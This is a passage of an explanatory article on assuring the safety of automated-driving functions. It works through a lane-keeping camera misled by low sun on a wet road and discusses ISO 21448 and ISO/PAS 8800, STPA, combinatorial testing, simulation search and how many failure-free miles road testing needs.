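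Crash records are a good source because they include conditions that designers might not imagine. But they can't include a condition that has never caused a recorded crash. Becker and colleagues offer their list as an aid to brainstorming rather than a complete inventory. The specialists they interviewed agreed that engineers are unlikely ever to find every unknown dangerous scenario.

### Low sun on a wet road

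Suppose a car stays in its lane by using a camera to follow the painted markings. After rain on a winter afternoon, it drives towards a low sun. In invented units, the paint normally has a brightness of 60 and the asphalt 15, so the paint is four times as bright. Sunlight reflected off the wet road adds 200 to both, raising them to 260 and 215, so the paint is now only about 1.2 times as bright.

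A smooth strip of tar sealing a joint in the road may reflect the sun even more strongly, at 400. If the software follows the most distinct line, it will follow the tar, which may lead out of the lane, even though the camera has measured the light correctly and the software has applied its rule.

Becker and colleagues list most of the contributing factors separately. Reflected light can prevent the camera from detecting lane markings, the markings can have too little contrast with the road, and the software can mistake skid marks or old markings for lane lines. Leaving the lane could injure someone and is not easy to control, so the process requires engineers to address it.

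Engineers could improve the function by checking the lane against other evidence, such as a map, a kerb or a crash barrier. They could also restrict it, for example by having the car stop changing lanes when its confidence in the markings is too low, follow other vehicles or landmarks for a few seconds, and then ask the driver to take over. Becker and colleagues studied a generic design and ran no tests or simulations, so they left the required confidence, contrast and light level to be determined.

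A simpler restriction would switch the function off whenever the road is wet and the sun is low and ahead. The car can calculate the sun's position from its clock, location and heading, so it doesn't need the camera to recognise glare. The operators at Thule similarly used the predictability of moonrise.

Handing over control creates a problem of its own, because the driver faces the same sun. Becker and colleagues suggest a formula for the rate at which neither the car nor the driver deals with a dangerous situation:

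rate = P₁ × [P₂ × P₃ + (1 − P₂) × P₄]

P₁ is how often such a situation arises, and P₂ is the chance that the car doesn't notice it. P₃ is the chance that the driver fails to prevent harm without an alert, and P₄ is the same chance with an alert. Suppose the situation arises once in 10,000 miles, P₂ is 5 percent, P₃ is 20 percent and P₄ is 1 percent. The rate of harm is then 0.0001 × (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about two cases per million miles. About half of those cases occur when the car doesn't notice the situation.

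The formula assumes that the probabilities are independent, as Becker and colleagues point out, but glare can make them dependent. If the sun also dazzles the driver and raises P₄ from 1 percent to 5 percent, the overall rate nearly triples.

### What machine learning adds

If a trained network detects the lane markings, its training images are part of its specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) supplements ISO 21448 for such systems. Under this guidance, engineers link each safety requirement to requirements for the training data, and look for gaps in the data as well as in the design. For the sunlit road, they would have to state how many images of low sun on wet asphalt the network needs, and check that the training data includes them.

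In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm show how engineers might derive such requirements. Their example is a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on approved motorways. If the software mistakes a similar nearby road for the motorway, it may offer the function where the driver still needs to steer.

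Under the older standard, ISO 26262, this hazard received the lowest rating, which requires no special safety measures. That rating depends partly on how often the situation arises, so a rare condition can lower a serious hazard's rating. The first risk assessment in ISO 21448 considers only how severe the harm could be and how hard it is to control, so the hazard stayed on the list.

Abbaspour and colleagues propose numerical requirements for the software that recognises approved roads. It should be right at least 99 percent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and differ in accuracy by no more than 2 percent between wet and dry roads. They present these requirements as a proof of concept, and the first two are hard to reconcile. At the five checks a second they specify elsewhere, the software would make 180,000 checks in ten hours, and 99 percent accuracy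 would allow 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is far stricter, unless a wrong answer that persists for many checks counts only once.

The requirement for wet roads could also miss failures that occur only when the road is wet and the sun is low and ahead. If the sun is in that position in only 1 percent of wet-road images, software that fails on all of those images would still pass.

Both documents are under revision. Work on revising ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO marked the machine-learning guidance for revision in February 2026, and two proposed projects that would have revised it in separate parts are listed as abandoned. A committee is also reviewing an ISO draft, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*, which would extend the approach beyond road vehicles.

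### Starting from a dangerous action

Engineers traditionally look for hazards by asking what could break. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they take each component, list the ways it can fail and work forwards to the consequences. In *fault tree analysis* (FTA), they start with an accident and work backwards to the failures that could combine to cause it. An FMEA of the lane-keeping camera would probably include a cracked lens and a loose cable, but it could easily leave out the combination of a clean lens and a wet road, because no component has failed.

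*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) focuses on actions instead. Nancy Leveson, who also ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, developed it for complex systems that rely on software. Analysts first define the accidents they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in each of which a controller, either a program or a person, receives information and issues commands. For each command, the analysts ask how giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or applying it for the wrong length of time could cause a hazard.

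For the car on the wet road, the answers might look like this.

| Problem with the command | Steering correction | Request that the driver take over |
|---|---|---|
| Giving it is dangerous | The car steers along the bright tar | The driver takes over while dazzled |
| It is missing | The car drifts and does not correct | The software is confident in the wrong line, so it makes no request |
| It comes at the wrong time | The correction comes after the car has crossed the line | The software waits for the glare to pass and asks too late |
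| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The car keeps turning after it is back in its lane | The alert stops before the driver responds |

Next, the analysts look for causes of each dangerous command. The cause may be a broken part, or it may be wrong information, as when the tar looks like a lane marking and the system issues a command that would be correct if it were one.

Starting from the unsafe action helps when the condition behind it is unknown. An analyst who has never thought about wet tar can still write down "the car steers along the wrong line with high confidence". Engineers can then guard against that action, whatever causes it, for example by comparing the planned path with a map. The guard will only work if the same condition doesn't also cause an error in the map check.

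The evidence that STPA finds more than fault-based methods is encouraging but limited. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply STPA and two fault-based methods, FTA and FMEA, to a train-door control, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students covered more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA, but people with little experience needed more time to use it. The experiment was small, and it counted requirements rather than accidents prevented.

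*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) describes a larger trial on a fully automated vehicle at the car-parts company Continental. Analysts identified 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands and 129 scenarios that could lead to them. The trial didn't include an FTA or FMEA analysis of the same vehicle, so these totals don't show how much those methods would have missed.

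Reports also differ on how quickly systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can be done. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites a study of a four-wheel-drive system in which STPA was much faster than the alternatives. Companies can use more than one method. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists STPA, fault tree analysis (FTA), and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) among the available techniques, and says that STPA may be better at revealing dangerous interactions, whether or not anything has failed.

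Any of these analyses can miss conditions outside the boundary the analysts draw. In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, Okada and Gallina argue that ISO 21448 is too centred on the car. It covers misuse by people who use the vehicle, but has no specific provision for triggering conditions that come from people outside it. They describe a video in which an oncoming driver flashes the headlights. Another driver understands the warning and slows down, just before a pedestrian with a pushchair appears from behind a queue of cars. A driverless car might detect the flashing lights perfectly and still not treat them as a warning. Okada and Gallina suggest analysing a whole junction, with the automated car as only one of its users. Their position paper applies the idea to six incidents, so it shows that the approach can be useful but not how much it would add.

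### Covering every pair

In *combinatorial testing*, engineers list the factors that might matter and a few settings for each, then choose a small group of tests that contains every pair of settings at least once. Here is such a group for four factors with three settings each.

| Test | Sun | Road | Markings | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Dry | Fresh | Nothing |
| 2 | High | Damp | Worn | Car |
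| 3 | High | Wet | Temporary | Lorry |
| 4 | Low, behind | Dry | Worn | Lorry |
| 5 | Low, behind | Damp | Temporary | Nothing |
| 6 | Low, behind | Wet | Fresh | Car |
| 7 | Low, ahead | Dry | Temporary | Car |
| 8 | Low, ahead | Damp | Fresh | Lorry |
| 9 | Low, ahead | Wet | Worn | Nothing |

The four factors have 81 possible combinations, but these nine tests cover all 54 pairs of conditions. Test 9, for example, combines low sun ahead with a wet road. If the car fails only when the road also has temporary markings, none of the nine tests will reveal the problem, because they cover only a third of the possible three-way combinations. Covering all of those takes 27 tests.

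The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Take the 100 conditions from the earlier calculation, in which a million random images left more than a third of all triples unseen. Each condition can be present or absent, so any three have eight possible settings, for a total of 1,293,600 across all triples. If testers toss a coin for every condition, a particular setting has a 7 in 8 chance of being missing from one test and a (7/8)ᴺ chance of being missing from all N. With 106 tests, the expected number of missing settings is 1,293,600 × (7/8)¹⁰⁶, or about 0.9. Since this average is below one, at least one set of 106 tests must cover every setting.

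However, a typical one of these tests would include half the conditions. A scene with rain, snow, glare, fog and 46 other complications may be impossible to stage, and if the car fails in it, engineers learn little about why.

The evidence for testing only small combinations of factors comes from ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at NIST examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two factors triggered between 70 and 97 percent of the failures in each, and no failure required more than six. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports NIST's conclusion that testers therefore need not test combinations of more than four to six factors. It adds that many testers stop at pairs because few tools can generate larger combinations, and some take days to do so.

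This finding may not apply to a car's camera. A web browser has a limited number of settings, which its programmers can list. The list of factors for an open road is incomplete, and combinatorial testing can't cover a factor that isn't on it. If the testers in the example had never thought of tar strips, they could run all 81 combinations on a test track without any tar and not find a problem.

Continuous factors are another difficulty. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that testers must divide them into a limited number of values. "Low sun" might mean anything from 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon, but the tar might shine into the camera only between 6 and 7, so a test at 10 degrees would miss it. One test often settles whether ordinary software works with a combination of settings, but a trained network may handle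 one image of low sun on a wet road and fail on the next, so a single passed test is weak evidence.

The method is probably more useful for finding gaps in data. Engineers can list the combinations of factors that occur where the car will drive and check which are missing from the training images. This doesn't depend on Kuhn's finding, though it still depends on the list of factors.

### Simulations that search for failures

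A simulator can run thousands of dangerous scenarios without hurting anyone. To find failures, engineers score each run, for example by the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane. The program keeps the runs that came closest to failure, changes their settings slightly, and repeats this until the car leaves the lane.

Suppose the sun's height, the sun's direction, the depth of the water and the wear of the markings each have ten levels, and only one of the 10,000 combinations makes the car fail. Finding it by choosing combinations at random would take 10,000 runs on average. If the score gets steadily worse as each factor approaches its dangerous level, the program can find the combination in about 40 runs by trying the ten levels of one factor at a time.

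This shortcut depends on the car's driving getting gradually worse as conditions approach those that make it fail. If the car stays perfectly centred in 9,999 combinations and leaves its lane in the last one, the search is no better than guessing. Classifiers can switch abruptly from one label to another, so it often makes more sense to search for falling confidence than for a wrong final label. Even that won't help if the network's confidence stays high.

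A search also isn't a good measure of how often a failure will happen, because it concentrates on dangerous settings. Engineers can correct for this if they control how often each condition appears. Suppose low sun on a wet road occurs in one of every 1,000 real scenes but in 500 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the car fails in 20 of those 500. Its failure rate in this condition is 4 percent, so the condition causes about one failure in 25,000 real scenes. The accuracy of this result depends on the one-in-1,000 estimate, which has to come from real roads.

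The simulated camera also has to resemble the real one. If the program draws wet asphalt as a darker surface but not as a mirror, the search will never find the bright tar. ISO notes that the windscreen's optical properties can affect a camera and that vibration can make a sensor's output noisy, and a simulator could easily omit both. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen in a real car. Repairs can look more effective on artificial images than on real ones, as Gairola and colleagues found when they trained a model on unusual combinations of objects.

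Becker and colleagues therefore recommend checking simulations against real data and confirming their results on a track and on roads. The methods also complement each other. A road test may reveal a new combination of weather and road surface, and engineers can then simulate a vehicle cutting in under those conditions instead of waiting for it to happen. ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, a summary by a standards body for vehicle development, calls this combination of methods crucial but says an earlier draft of ISO 21448 gave no details on how to combine them.

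### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a car fails with probability p in any one mile, and its miles are independent. The chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n miles without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. To show with the same confidence that it is below one per 100 million miles, close to the rate of deaths in American traffic, they need 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover that distance.

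One failure raises the required distance to about 474 million miles. Even a car that averages one failure in 200 million miles, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 million miles without a failure.

Road testing is more practical for common failures, and engineers can establish less from it alone as failures become rarer and more serious. Becker and colleagues cite a rate of 43 lane-change crashes per billion miles on American highways. Engineers could rule out a rate that high with about 70 million failure-free miles. Abbaspour and colleagues use an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres, which takes three million kilometres to test.

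The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that testers notice every failure and that the software doesn't change. If a company updates its software every two months, the fleet above drives only about 3.7 million miles on each version. Some of the earlier miles may still be relevant, depending on what changed, but a repair can introduce a new problem. Becker and colleagues warn that engineers may have to restart the search for unknown scenarios after each repair.

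Above all, testing has to resemble use. Suppose customers drive one mile in 1,000 on a wet road in low sun, and the car fails once in 10,000 such miles. That is one failure in 10 million miles overall. If the company tests in a desert city, where only one mile in 100,000 is like that, 300 million test miles will include 3,000 such miles, and the chance of seeing no failure is 74 percent. If it sees none, the company will probably conclude that its car fails less than once in 100 million miles, although the true rate for customers is ten times that.

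### Learning from a limited release

Companies can't wait for hundreds of millions of failure-free miles, so they usually release a product in stages, starting with a few cars, an easy area or a human supervisor. This limits the damage from an unknown condition but can't rule one out. After n failure-free miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is still 3/n per mile, so the record is consistent with an average of up to three failures over the next n miles. A company that doubles its total mileage at each stage faces that risk every time.

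Near misses provide information sooner than crashes because they are more common. If there is one crash for every 1,000 near misses of a certain kind, and a fleet has 50 near misses in five million miles, engineers would expect about one crash in 100 million miles. The ratio is the weak point of this estimate because engineers can learn it only from crashes. A ratio taken from human drivers may not apply to a car that makes different mistakes.

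Some near misses also don't appear in the car's own records. If the car follows the tar into an empty lane with high confidence, its log will show normal driving. Engineers need a separate source to detect the error, such as a map, a roadside camera or a supervising driver who grabs the wheel. Becker and colleagues suggest comparing the path the car planned with the one it actually took, which could reveal crosswinds or black ice that the camera can't detect. This comparison wouldn't reveal the car's mistake about the tar, because the car would follow its wrong plan exactly.

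Monitoring can also help engineers estimate how often new kinds of surprises will appear. Suppose they sort every unexpected event into kinds, and after one million miles 40 kinds have appeared exactly once. An estimate named after mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides 40 by one million, which suggests that the fleet will meet a new kind about once every 25,000 miles. A preliminary version of ISO 21448 included a similar idea, a target number of miles without any new dangerous scenario. Becker and colleagues add that if a test meant to demonstrate safety keeps turning up new scenarios, engineers should go back to collecting data.

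After release, engineers still have to act on what they find. ISO/PAS 8800, as Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, requires a company to have a procedure for dealing with unacceptable risks and to approve any modified AI system again before putting it back on the road. Reapproval slows repairs, so a known danger may stay on the road while engineers test the fix. Restricting the function in the meantime can reduce that risk. A company that learns about the tar could switch off lane-keeping on wet roads in low sun the same day, and take longer to retrain the network.
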